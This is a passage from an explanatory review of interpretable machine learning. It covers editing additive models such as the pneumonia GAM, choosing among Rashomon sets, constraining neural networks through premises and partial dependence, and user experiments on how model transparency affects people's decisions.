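Editing the graph after training avoids this because the other terms don't change. Caruana and colleagues centre each graph so that its average score over all patients is zero, which means that deleting one leaves the average total unchanged. Individual totals can still change. In the example, not having asthma had slightly raised the predicted risk of the other 900 patients, so deleting the term lowers their risk from 11% to 10.2%. Raising the score for having asthma to match the score for not having it leaves their risk at 11%.

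Even with these changes, the model does not give the risk for a patient with asthma who is sent home, because the data contain very little information about such patients. Doctors can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but they have to decide by how much.

### GAM Changer

Caruana and several others later built a tool for such edits, GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability, Then What?*. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, level it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall throughout, or delete its effect. The screen shows how each edit changes accuracy and which kinds of patient it affects most. The tool also keeps a history of edits, which users can explain or undo.

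A physician and three researchers used the tool to edit the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, smoothed the rise in predicted risk between ages 81 and 87, and raised the predicted risk of patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones. The last edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted death for two survivors among the 5,000 patients they had loaded. Both were among the 28 patients in the selected age range, a group that the tool showed was disproportionately female.

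Another physician edited a model, based on data from 26,564 children, that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103 to 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked, and levelled the dip. The same physician kept a plateau in the curve for fast breathing instead of straightening it, because many children with asthma or bronchiolitis breathe that fast and do not need treatment for sepsis.

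These physicians belonged to the research team. For an outside test, Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to spend about an hour each editing a model of loan repayment. The data scientists rated the tool an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all of them gave it the top score for enjoyment. Two already had to remove counterintuitive patterns at work because lenders must explain refusals to applicants. But all seven were recruited through the web page of a software library for GAMs, so they probably already liked such models. The study also did not measure whether the edits improved anyone's decisions. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital.

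### Choosing from many accurate models

Editing a model by hand can make it fit the data badly. Another approach relies on the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process as an "interaction bottleneck", in which an expert finds a flaw, a modeller reformulates the problem and retrains, and the expert finds another flaw. If a computer has already listed all the good models of a certain kind, it can search the list for one that meets a new requirement. The tool TimberTrek lets people browse the 1,365 best small decision trees for a set of recidivism records.

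A GAM's curves can vary continuously, so nobody can list all the good ones. Zhong and colleagues describe them with a formula instead. Let ω be the heights of all the steps in a model's graphs. The good models, for example those within 1% of the lowest loss, are approximately those that satisfy

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ**Q**(ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

This is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, with its centre at ω_c. The matrix **Q** makes it long in directions where the graphs can change with little loss of fit, and short in directions where a small change makes the fit much worse. When a user draws a curve that falls outside the ellipsoid, the program finds the nearest model inside it. In a diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure had a jump at about 60. A curve with the jump removed fell outside the ellipsoid, so the program took about two thousandths of a second to find one with a smaller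 jump. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on four datasets but not with users.

In *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models*, Profitlich and Sonntag (2019) describe a web page that lets kidney doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin build scoring systems with RiskSLIM. A doctor chooses an outcome, such as rejection of a transplanted kidney within a week, then picks the candidate inputs and sets the model's size and running time. The page displays the finished score and its error rates at different cut-offs. A doctor who dislikes the result can change these choices and run the program again, but the paper does not describe a way to set a sign constraint. Clinicians were still testing the system when the paper was written, and it reports no results.

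Newer work has made the lists faster to compute and easier to view. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds almost all the near-optimal small decision trees, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than before. *VAR* (2025) is a visual tool for comparing such sets of models. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) offers a dashboard that shows details such as how much the good models' predictions differ for each case.

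### A physician builds a seizure score

Rudin and colleagues imagine how a physician might use such tools to build a seizure score similar to 2HELPS2B:

1. The physician has more than 70 clinical variables and splits the continuous ones, such as age, into yes-or-no inputs.
2. The physician fits a Lasso logistic regression and rounds its coefficients. The resulting model uses only one input and is not very accurate. Rounding turns every coefficient below 0.5 into zero, even when many small ones together carry a lot of information.
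3. The physician now thinks that the model should depend heavily on age, and that its false positive rate should be below 20% when its true positive rate is above 70%.
4. Software for scoring systems shows that boosted trees are much more accurate than the first model, and that a whole set of scoring systems is about as accurate as the trees.
5. Some of these scores leave out age and break the limit on errors, so the physician adds both requirements and the software narrows its search.
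6. The physician looks through the remaining models and adjusts the points for age and other important inputs by hand, without losing predictive ability.
7. The physician tests the chosen score on new patients, and other physicians then adopt it.

Ideally, the work up to the sixth step takes a few hours. When Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021, a single run of a method like RiskSLIM could take up to an hour, which is too slow for someone who wants to adjust the constraints several times.

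The example shows that seeing a bad model can prompt an expert to state a requirement, and that a doubtful requirement can easily be added this way. The real 2HELPS2B does not use the patient's age, yet it predicts well. A physician who insisted on age might have had to give up one of the EEG patterns to make room for it. It would help if, between the fifth and sixth steps, the software compared the best score that uses age with the best score overall.

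### Tests with users

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, tested whether people without training in machine learning could correct a model by choosing among good alternatives. Their model recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored patches from other photographs. The researchers had added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 species, so the model learned to rely on the squares. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every patch that focused on a square. On average, participants removed 81 patches in 34 minutes. Computation took 2.1 of those minutes, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

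The participants knew what to look for, so the experiment tested the tool rather than their judgement. The problem with wheezing also appears with this method. In one case, removing a patch roughly doubled the weight on another that looked fairly different, so a user has to inspect the model again after each correction.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 14 university students to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The students could see a more accurate rule as a guide, but most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One said that concentrating on accuracy might lead her to "illogical choices". The students had to rely on their own knowledge but were not experts, and one wanted to be told what a normal resting blood pressure was. In a second study, with 43 participants, people who could edit a model's rules understood it better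 than those who could only read them. Automatic suggestions for improving the rules reduced the number of edits people made and the time they took.

### True patterns that experts want to change

If people prefer their own rules to more accurate ones, an expert with an editing tool may "correct" something true. A possible example is the fall in risk after the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues thought it was probably an accident of small numbers, but noted that people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians who later raised the risk did not know which explanation was right. They argued that sending home someone who needs care is worse than admitting someone who does not. This is reasonable, although Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous for weak patients and that those at low risk are safer at home.

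Comparing many good models can help separate real patterns from accidents. In a model of intensive care patients, Zhong and colleagues noticed a deep dip in the curve for a measure of lung function. They sampled 10,000 nearly equally good models and found a downward jump at the same place in 7,012 of them, but some of the others jumped upward. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that range, so there was too little data to determine the direction. An expert can therefore smooth such a dip without overruling real evidence.

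This check would not have helped with asthma. The lower death rate was a real pattern in the records, so good models would tend to include it. If deleting the asthma term took a model outside the ellipsoid, the program would suggest the nearest accurate model, which might restore part of the effect. A model's accuracy on past patients shows how well it predicts deaths under the care they received, but the hospital needed to know what would happen without that care.

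The same doubt applies to a warning that Donnelly and colleagues present as an advantage of their method. While simplifying a model of skin cancer, they removed nine patches that seemed irrelevant or redundant, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned that removing a tenth would lower accuracy too much, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They conclude that the program prevented an unreasonable change. But they had wanted to remove the patch because it seemed medically irrelevant. If they were right, much of the model's accuracy came from something other than the disease, and the model might do badly at a hospital whose photographs lacked it.

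Experts who agree about the facts can also want different edits. The loan model in the GAM Changer study gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those whose debts were 3% to 8% of their income. Five of the seven data scientists found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One did not want to penalize people for having no debt. The other wanted the curve to move in only one direction, and expected inputs such as the number of open accounts to capture inexperience. That expectation is only partly justified, because those terms had been fitted alongside the original curve and would not adjust unless somebody retrained the model. A third kept the pattern and smoothed only its small bumps, and a fourth would have asked finance experts first. The suggested tasks had included raising this score,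 so the study may overstate how many people would do so unprompted.

This disagreement is about whether a lender should use a pattern that everyone accepts as plausible, so more data would not settle it. GAM Changer's history can show who made an edit and why, but somebody still has to decide whose edit to keep. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot stop a user from introducing a harmful bias or manipulating predictions, and they call for guidelines on editing and research on how to audit it.

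## Turning a user's requirements into constraints on neural networks

Physicians could correct the pneumonia model because each of its graphs covered one or two named inputs. A neural network has no such parts. It passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Only the first layer's weights apply to inputs a user can name, because later layers receive the outputs of earlier units, which have no names.

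Limiting a single weight guarantees little about how an input affects the prediction. For example, even if a positive weight connects hypertension to a unit, hypertension may still lower the predicted risk because the unit's outgoing weights may be negative. Limiting the number of weights makes a network easier to trace, but *The Standard Interpretable Model* points out that this restricts how the network computes, not what its parts mean.

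If none of a network's weights can be negative, raising an input can never lower the output. But *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* notes that with the most popular unit functions, such a network can approximate only convex curves, which never level off. It could not learn that concrete gains strength quickly at first and slowly later. The paper solves this by adding two more kinds of unit function.

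Another option is to give each input its own small network and add up the results, as in a generalized additive model. Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2023), in *Exploring the Balance between Interpretability and Performance*, let users add penalties of their choice to such a model. In tests on 56 datasets, none of the 12 other models beat it, on average, on both performance and interpretability. This approach works when the inputs have names, as in a hospital record, but does not help with photographs, where each input is a pixel.

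### From a premise to a model

The theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, published in June 2026, starts from the user instead of the weights. The modeller first writes down premises about what makes a model interpretable to a particular person or group. The paper works through the case of an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, for whom it sets out three premises:

- The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept they share, such as "round".
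- Only these concepts may affect the prediction.
- The model may combine the concepts only in ways the user can follow.

The modeller then restates each premise as a symmetry, a change that must leave something the same. The third premise, for example, applies to a user who can follow only straight-line effects. Let *c* be the score for one concept, such as an apple's roundness, and *f*(*c*) the prediction.

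1. On a straight line, the value at any point is the average of the values at equal distances on either side. The symmetry is therefore ½[*f*(*c* + δ) + *f*(*c* − δ)] = *f*(*c*), for every *c* and δ. The line 2*c* + 1 passes. At *c* = 3 with δ = 1, its neighbours are 9 and 5, which average 7, the value at 3. The curve *c*² fails, because 16 and 4 average 10, not 9.
2. Nobody can check every δ, so the modeller lets δ shrink towards zero. The symmetry becomes the constraint *f*″(*c*) = 0, which means that the slope never changes. For *c*², *f*″ is 2 everywhere.
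3. One way to use the constraint is as a penalty in training: minimize Loss(θ) + λ·|*f*″(*c*)|, averaged over the training cases. Here θ stands for the network's weights and λ for the weight on the penalty.
4. The other way is to solve the equation. Every solution has the form *f*(*c*) = θ₁*c* + θ₀, so the modeller builds this formula into the model and leaves only θ₁ and θ₀ for training to find.

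The result is an ordinary linear model, which most modellers would have chosen without the theory. The derivation is more useful when the premises are less familiar or have to work together. For instance, the third premise alone would let the slope depend on anything else in the input, so that red apples followed one line and green apples another. The second premise prevents this by requiring the form

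*f*(*z*) = *F*(*c*₁(*z*), …, *c*ₗ(*z*))

where *z* is the raw input, such as an image, and the *c*'s are the concept scores. If two images have the same scores, they must get the same prediction.

The theory also gives a measure of how far an existing network breaks the second premise. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the only concept depends on the first, and the prediction changes at a rate of 3 with respect to the first number and 4 with respect to the second. The violation is the share of the summed squared rates that the concept does not account for, 4²/(3² + 4²) = 0.64. A score of 0 means the concepts account for every small change in the prediction, and a score of 1 means they account for none.

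For the first premise, the user ranks pairs of examples. If the user considers one apple rounder than another, the model must give the first apple a higher score for "round", but the size of the difference does not matter.

### Tests on language and image models

Many researchers use large pretrained models to label images with concepts instead of asking people to do it. In a test of whether three such models understood "red", all three often misordered copies of a digit shown in increasingly intense red. Two of them could also change their answer about which of two images was redder when the images swapped places. For one of these two, matching each image to the nearest in an ordered series of examples gave a perfect ranking without any retraining, so the model had contained the information but had not used it in its answers.

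The researchers also measured how far predictions depend on concepts. When the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, the violation score was above 0.8, which suggests that most of what determined the answer lay outside the written reasoning. Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, scored below 0.1 when the researchers counted only about 500 of its 33,000 labelled concepts. But nobody can follow 500 concepts at once, and when the researchers kept only the 16 most active, the model's predictions got worse.

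Finally, they trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next word from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) They then added a residual, a second component that can use information outside the concepts:

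prediction = *F*(*c*(*z*)) + *r*(*z*)

*F* was trained as if the residual *r* did not exist, so that anyone could switch *r* off and recover the pure concept model. This version had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based designs compared.

The results support a weaker claim than the abstract's conclusion that such models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". The paper reports that residuals closed most, but not all, of the gap in perplexity. With the residual on, the prediction also depends on information outside the concepts, which violates the second premise. Turning it off makes the model perform about as poorly as the one that used concepts alone. A user could still steer the model, but couldn't account for everything it predicts. Switching on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of related words, and the average effect of changing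 a concept was the same with or without the residual.

### Constraining an average effect

A method from July 2026 asks for less. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, leave the network's internal workings free and constrain only its partial dependence, the average effect of one input on the prediction. One of their datasets gives the strength of 1,030 samples of concrete, along with their age and ingredients. To find the partial dependence at 28 days, one sets the age of every sample to 28, keeps its ingredients, and averages the network's predictions. For any age *a*,

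PD(*a*) = (1/*N*)·Σᵢ *h*(*a*, xᵢ)

where *h* is the network and xᵢ the ingredients of sample *i*. The paper that introduced the dataset led Claes and colleagues to assume that strength grows with the logarithm of age, so that each doubling of age adds the same amount. Their constraint is

PD(*a*) = φ₀·ln(*a*) + φ₁, for every age *a*

The expert supplies the shape, and training finds φ₀ and φ₁. Because an exact match is hard to achieve, they turn the constraint into a penalty and minimize

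(1 − λ)·(mean squared prediction error) + λ·(mean squared gap between the two sides)

They measured the gap either at the ages in the training data or at evenly spaced ages across a wider range.

The constrained networks predicted concrete strength better than unconstrained ones with 25 or 50 training samples, but the unconstrained networks did as well with 100. The choice of ages for the constraints mattered most when the networks predicted beyond their training data. Among networks trained on concrete no more than 15 days old, only those constrained at evenly spaced ages did well on the 706 older samples, with errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. The results were similar for predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers.

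Claes and colleagues also tried a constraint based on a wrong belief, that strength grows with the square root of age. On ordinary tests, this constraint gave no benefit. On the older samples, it worked almost as well as the logarithm, presumably because a roughly correct shape is much better than none where there are no data.

An average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. Suppose a lender wants paying on time to reduce the predicted risk of default. For 80 of 100 applicants, one more month of good payments lowers the predicted risk by two percentage points, but for the other 20 it raises the risk by three. The average change is (−160 + 60)/100, or a fall of one point, so the network satisfies a constraint on the average even though paying on time counts against a fifth of the applicants. The monotonic credit model described earlier rules this out for every applicant with a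 recorded payment history. Claes and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest constraining the curve for each individual case in future work.

### Penalties and built-in guarantees

In the terms used for scoring systems, a penalty is a soft preference and a restriction built into the architecture is a hard constraint. Modellers can add a penalty to almost any network. Repetto (2021), in *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning*, had already proposed stating knowledge about a network's behaviour as soft constraints. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, can make violations rare, but some may remain in new cases unless training solves the problem exactly.

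A penalty also acts only where the modeller applies it. In one small test of the Standard Interpretable Model, the researchers penalised violations of the second premise at a single point. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the network behaved at that point much like one with the restriction built in. The improvement did not extend to the whole input space, whereas the network with the built-in restriction obeyed it everywhere.

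*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) shows how a penalty can fail on real data. Pinto and Paquette wanted to detect pupils who "game" algebra software by guessing or by asking for hints until it gives the answer. An expert had previously described 13 patterns of this behaviour, such as asking for help and then entering two similar wrong answers. They designed a network whose only adjustable weights form patterns of the same kind, and which flags a sequence of actions if it matches any pattern completely. One of the penalties on the weights, |*w*² − *w*|, is zero when a weight *w* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. It pushes each weight towards 1, meaning that a feature is part of the pattern, or 0, meaning that it is not.

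The network was nearly as accurate as the expert's patterns, with a kappa of 0.319 against 0.330. Kappa measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But another penalty, meant to keep the patterns short, did not work well. The final 132 patterns had 12 features on average, compared with about five in the expert's, and none matched an expert pattern. A hard limit of seven features, the most in any of the expert's patterns, would have prevented such long patterns, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

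A restriction built into a model is a guarantee only if no other part of the model can override it. Claes and colleagues tested APHYNITY, an earlier method that adds the logarithmic formula to the output of a network. Because the network also receives the concrete's age as an input, it can undo the formula's effect. When trained only on young concrete, the combined model did not follow a logarithmic curve at later ages.

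The first premise, that the model and the user agree on what a concept means, depends most on the actual user but has the weakest guarantee. *The Standard Interpretable Model* describes built-in constraints as holding for every input, but its proof for this premise covers only the pairs of examples that the user has ranked, so the model could still put two new apples in the wrong order. The story models enforced this premise only through a penalty, and the paper leaves open how to build it in at scale.

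Which approach is better depends on why the user wants the property. A lender that promises customers paying on time will never count against them needs a built-in guarantee. An engineer who thinks strength is roughly logarithmic in age should prefer a penalty, so that the data can correct a mistaken belief. But somebody still has to choose λ, which has no everyday meaning, unlike SLIM's penalty on each input. Claes and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept whichever gave the most accurate predictions. They did not try zero, so the data could reduce the influence of the expert's belief but not remove it.

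### Whose requirements these are

The physicians at the sleep laboratory stated their own demands. Software extracted the 623 concepts for the story models, and researchers wrote the premises of the Standard Interpretable Model for an imagined user. Five months earlier, many of the same researchers had hypothesised in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) that a different set of four symmetries was sufficient. The June paper leaves open whether its own set of three is complete and reports no user study that could settle the matter.

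The paper argues that once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question that needs no user study, but that choosing the premises and deciding how to present the model do need one. This division is reasonable, but a proof that a model satisfies the premises is of little use to a doctor who would not have chosen them. The proof also can't show that the doctor will predict the model's behaviour correctly, and the paper agrees that user studies are needed to test this.

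Claes and colleagues took their curves from papers about the datasets, so the knowledge came from the field but not from anyone who would use the network. Pinto and Paquette came closest to a real audience, because they based the form of their patterns on how an expert reasoned aloud about pupils' actions. They propose testing whether people can use the patterns to predict the model's output, but have not yet done so. Such a test matters because 132 patterns with 12 features each are much harder to take in than 13 with five.

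These methods also require more of the user. Ranking examples is easy. A dermatologist, for example, could say which of two moles has the more irregular border without knowing any mathematics. The second premise is harder because the user has to list every concept that may affect the prediction. For the third, the user must describe the acceptable formulas by the changes that leave them the same. Partial dependence requires the user to specify the shape of a curve, and a doctor may know that risk rises with age without knowing whether it rises logarithmically.

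Translating the sleep physicians' three demands into the theory's terms would take work. The theory's recipe for sparsity removes a concept that the modeller has already chosen to leave out, whereas SLIM selected the best five inputs automatically. The paper's four worked examples of the third premise do not include an effect that can go in only one direction, such as hypertension never lowering the score. A limit on false positives concerns a model's errors, so it fits none of the three premises. A modeller could add these demands separately, but would have to work out how.

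Even with careful rankings, a network may not learn the concept the user meant. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain that if two concepts always change together in the data, no method can separate them from those data alone. If every mole with an irregular border in the dermatologist's examples is also large, a network could learn size instead of irregularity, match every ranking, and still misjudge a small irregular mole. The modeller would need examples in which one property changes without the other.

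Networks may also contain structure that people have no words for yet, and reading familiar concepts into it can mislead, as Joshi and colleagues note. Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that models designed around a field's own constraints presuppose technical and domain expertise, which excludes people without it. A network that uses a dermatologist's concepts may satisfy all three premises for the dermatologist but none for the patient.

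## Experiments on whether sparse, visible models help the people who use them

A person can work through a model correctly and still make bad decisions with it. To test whether a short, visible model improves decisions, researchers can give people the same predictions, vary only what they see of the model, and compare their decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance.

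### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden model

The workers estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 workers to five groups. For four groups, the model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and workers saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight inputs for each apartment. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded price for every typical apartment.

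After ten practice apartments, each person judged ten typical apartments and then two odd ones. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the person's guess at it, *u* the person's own estimate and *a* the real price, the measures are:

- simulation error, |*m* − *g*|
- distance from the model, |*m* − *u*|
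- price error, |*a* − *u*|

The 2021 version of the paper gives the averages for the typical apartments:

| Group | People | Simulation error | Distance from the model | Price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
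| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

The short, visible model was by far the easiest to simulate. But the people who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. Zeng and colleagues also set a limit of eight for their recidivism scores, but those scores require simpler arithmetic. A reader only adds a few small whole numbers, whereas the apartment model multiplied quantities in different units by coefficients such as $350,000 per bathroom. The apartment model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think may have looked like a mistake. A sign constraint would have prevented the negative weight, though the experiments did not test one.

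The researchers expected the group with two visible inputs, who could simulate the model, to follow its predictions more closely than the group with eight hidden inputs, but they found no significant difference. This was despite the first group saying they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates of typical prices, which were less accurate on average than the model's.

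The second experiment used 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused the first group. The results for how well people could simulate the model and how closely they followed it were much the same, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

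|final estimate − first estimate| / |*m* − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has gone halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the short, visible model and the long, hidden one. It also did not matter whether the researchers called the source of the hidden predictions a model or a human expert.

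### Catching the model's mistakes

The experiments used the odd apartments to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One invented apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet, so the model added a total of $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

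The other odd apartment was a real one with two bathrooms and one bedroom. The groups did not differ clearly in how far their estimates were from the model's, but those who saw the coefficients estimated the real price less accurately. People who had no model did better than those who had one.

The researchers suggest two causes. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself. People may also have stuck too closely to their guess at the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, as the model did. Those who didn't know it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. Staying close to that lower guess would have helped them correct the model's overestimate.

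In the third experiment, people recorded their own estimates first, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, the 800 participants skipped that step, and half of them saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. With the warning, the difference practically disappeared for one unusual apartment and was not statistically significant for the other.

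This fits the idea that the coefficients distracted people, but it doesn't prove it. A warning would help anyone who had missed the problem for any reason, and the experiments did not record what people looked at or thought about. Seeing how the model reached a price may also have made the price easier to accept. Either way, the harm came from showing people the coefficients while they were making their decisions. The number of inputs did not strongly affect how well people caught mistakes, so these results are not an argument against fitting models with few inputs.

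These results are a reason to change how the model is displayed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking for the user's own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until the user asks for them. Seeing the coefficients hindered users, but it helped the researchers predict where the model would fail. They point out that they could design the odd apartments only because they had seen the large coefficient for bathrooms.

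### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

The apartment experiments compared only two lengths of one kind of model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the complexity of rule sets more finely. The researchers recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question. The rules described which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

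Participants did one of three tasks in each question. They used the rules to choose a food or medicine (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules (verification), or said whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed (a counterfactual question). The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of items in each rule's output, and how often the same condition appeared. They also varied the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that recur in several rules). In some rule sets they named each concept and defined it on a separate line, and in others they wrote it out in full wherever it occurred.

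Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra rule added about one second. Repeating a condition made little difference. By the published p-values, the effect of length was statistically significant only for medicines, although the paper's text attributes this result to the recipes. The ranking of these effects is uncertain because *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, found that extra lines slowed people most.

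In both versions, people were slower when concepts had names and separate definitions, by 8 to 13 seconds in the later version. This is surprising because the names made the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues think the extra lines may have made the rules harder to scan. The result suggests that shortening a model by inventing intermediate concepts can slow its readers down, but it may not apply to concepts they already know, such as "hypertension" for a doctor.

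None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. A refused borrower or a prisoner preparing for parole is likely to ask counterfactual questions, so a model that passes a simulation test may still be hard to use for the purpose its audience cares about.

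The strict selection also limits the results. Many of the excluded workers were probably rushing to get paid, but others may have found the rules too difficult, and their difficulties do not appear in the averages.

### Trees, tables and rules

The best format among trees, tables and lists of rules also varies between studies. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had business students classify cases, check statements against a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent. Decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry did best on accuracy, speed and confidence combined. The 24-row table proposed earlier for the apnea score would be such a table. However, the students had never used any of the formats and had only two classes to choose between. Lage and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which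 people preferred trees to tables in games.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only trees, using 98 questions and 69 respondents, including both novices and experts in data mining. They varied the number of leaves (the end points of a tree) and the number of branches at each split. But question depth, which is how far down the tree a person has to go to answer a question, mattered most.

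For a nurse who classifies one patient at a time, it may therefore be better to limit path length than the size of the whole tree. An auditor who has to check every path would still want a small tree. Modellers can write either limit into the training problem, but a request for a "simple tree" does not specify which.

People can also read a decision tree correctly but misjudge which inputs matter most. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 experiment in which people asked to name a tree's most important input tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily the most important. This is like mistaking the apnea points for a ranking of risk factors.

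People may not find the shortest model the most convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 online workers. In the comparisons of length, workers said which was more plausible, a short rule or a long one that covered a similar number of cases. The rules were on subjects such as traffic accidents, films and poisonous mushrooms. Workers showed no preference for short rules, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones.

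Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they define by how accurately people apply a model to new cases. They link the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. If that is the cause, a modeller who adds conditions to please an audience is exploiting an error in the audience's reasoning. The workers were also judging subjects they knew little about, and experts might have better reasons for wanting more detail.

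### What "seven plus or minus two" can justify

Modellers who argue for short models cite the figure of seven, plus or minus two, from an article by Miller that discussed two kinds of experiment. In one, people had to identify a tone from a known set, and they began to make mistakes when the set had more than about six. In the other, they repeated lists of digits or words from memory, and managed about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity of the two numbers was a coincidence.

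The items in the second kind of experiment are chunks, units that a person already knows. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters, but only three chunks to a reader who recognizes the names of three American agencies. Later research lowered the estimate of how many chunks people can hold at once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded in 2001 that the limit is only about four, based on experiments in which people could not easily rehearse or group the items.

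These memory limits do not determine how many terms a score should have. The sleep laboratory's five terms and the recidivism scores' eight both fall within Miller's range of five to nine but exceed Cowan's limit of four. More importantly, a doctor with a printed card does not have to remember the terms, only the running total and the current line. Lage and colleagues' participants had the rules in front of them and were not significantly less accurate with ten rules than with two.

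Memory matters more when people use a model without looking at it. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), a small study of ways to summarise database results, people sorted records well with a decision tree in view, but their accuracy fell considerably when they worked from memory. Even then, the number of terms is a poor guide to how hard a model is to remember. Sokol and Vogt note that repeated exposure lets people form new chunks that they can later retrieve from long-term memory. A neurologist who uses 2HELPS2B every day may remember its six items as one name.

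Short-term memory may also limit how well people understand a model as a whole. This could be why the verbal rule given for the apnea score left out a combination, even though the score was limited to five terms. Practical concerns like the time it takes to collect the answers and the risk of errors on the form are better reasons for a limit of five or eight. These concerns vary by clinic or court, so the right limit does too.

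### Transparency and comprehension

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. A person must also use background knowledge to reason about what the model shows, and may lack that knowledge or reason badly. For example, a linear model with few terms can be fully visible and still mean nothing to its reader if its inputs are complex quantities computed by another program. A patient may also find a small decision tree useless even if it is clear to an engineer.

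They add that a model designed to be readable gives its modeller little freedom to adapt the explanation to someone else. They propose letting software do part of the reasoning. A program can extract from a large tree the short rule that applies to one person, or find the smallest change that would move that person to a neighbouring leaf with a different prediction. The program produces these explanations after training, but they are true because they come from the model's own structure and not from a second model that imitates it.

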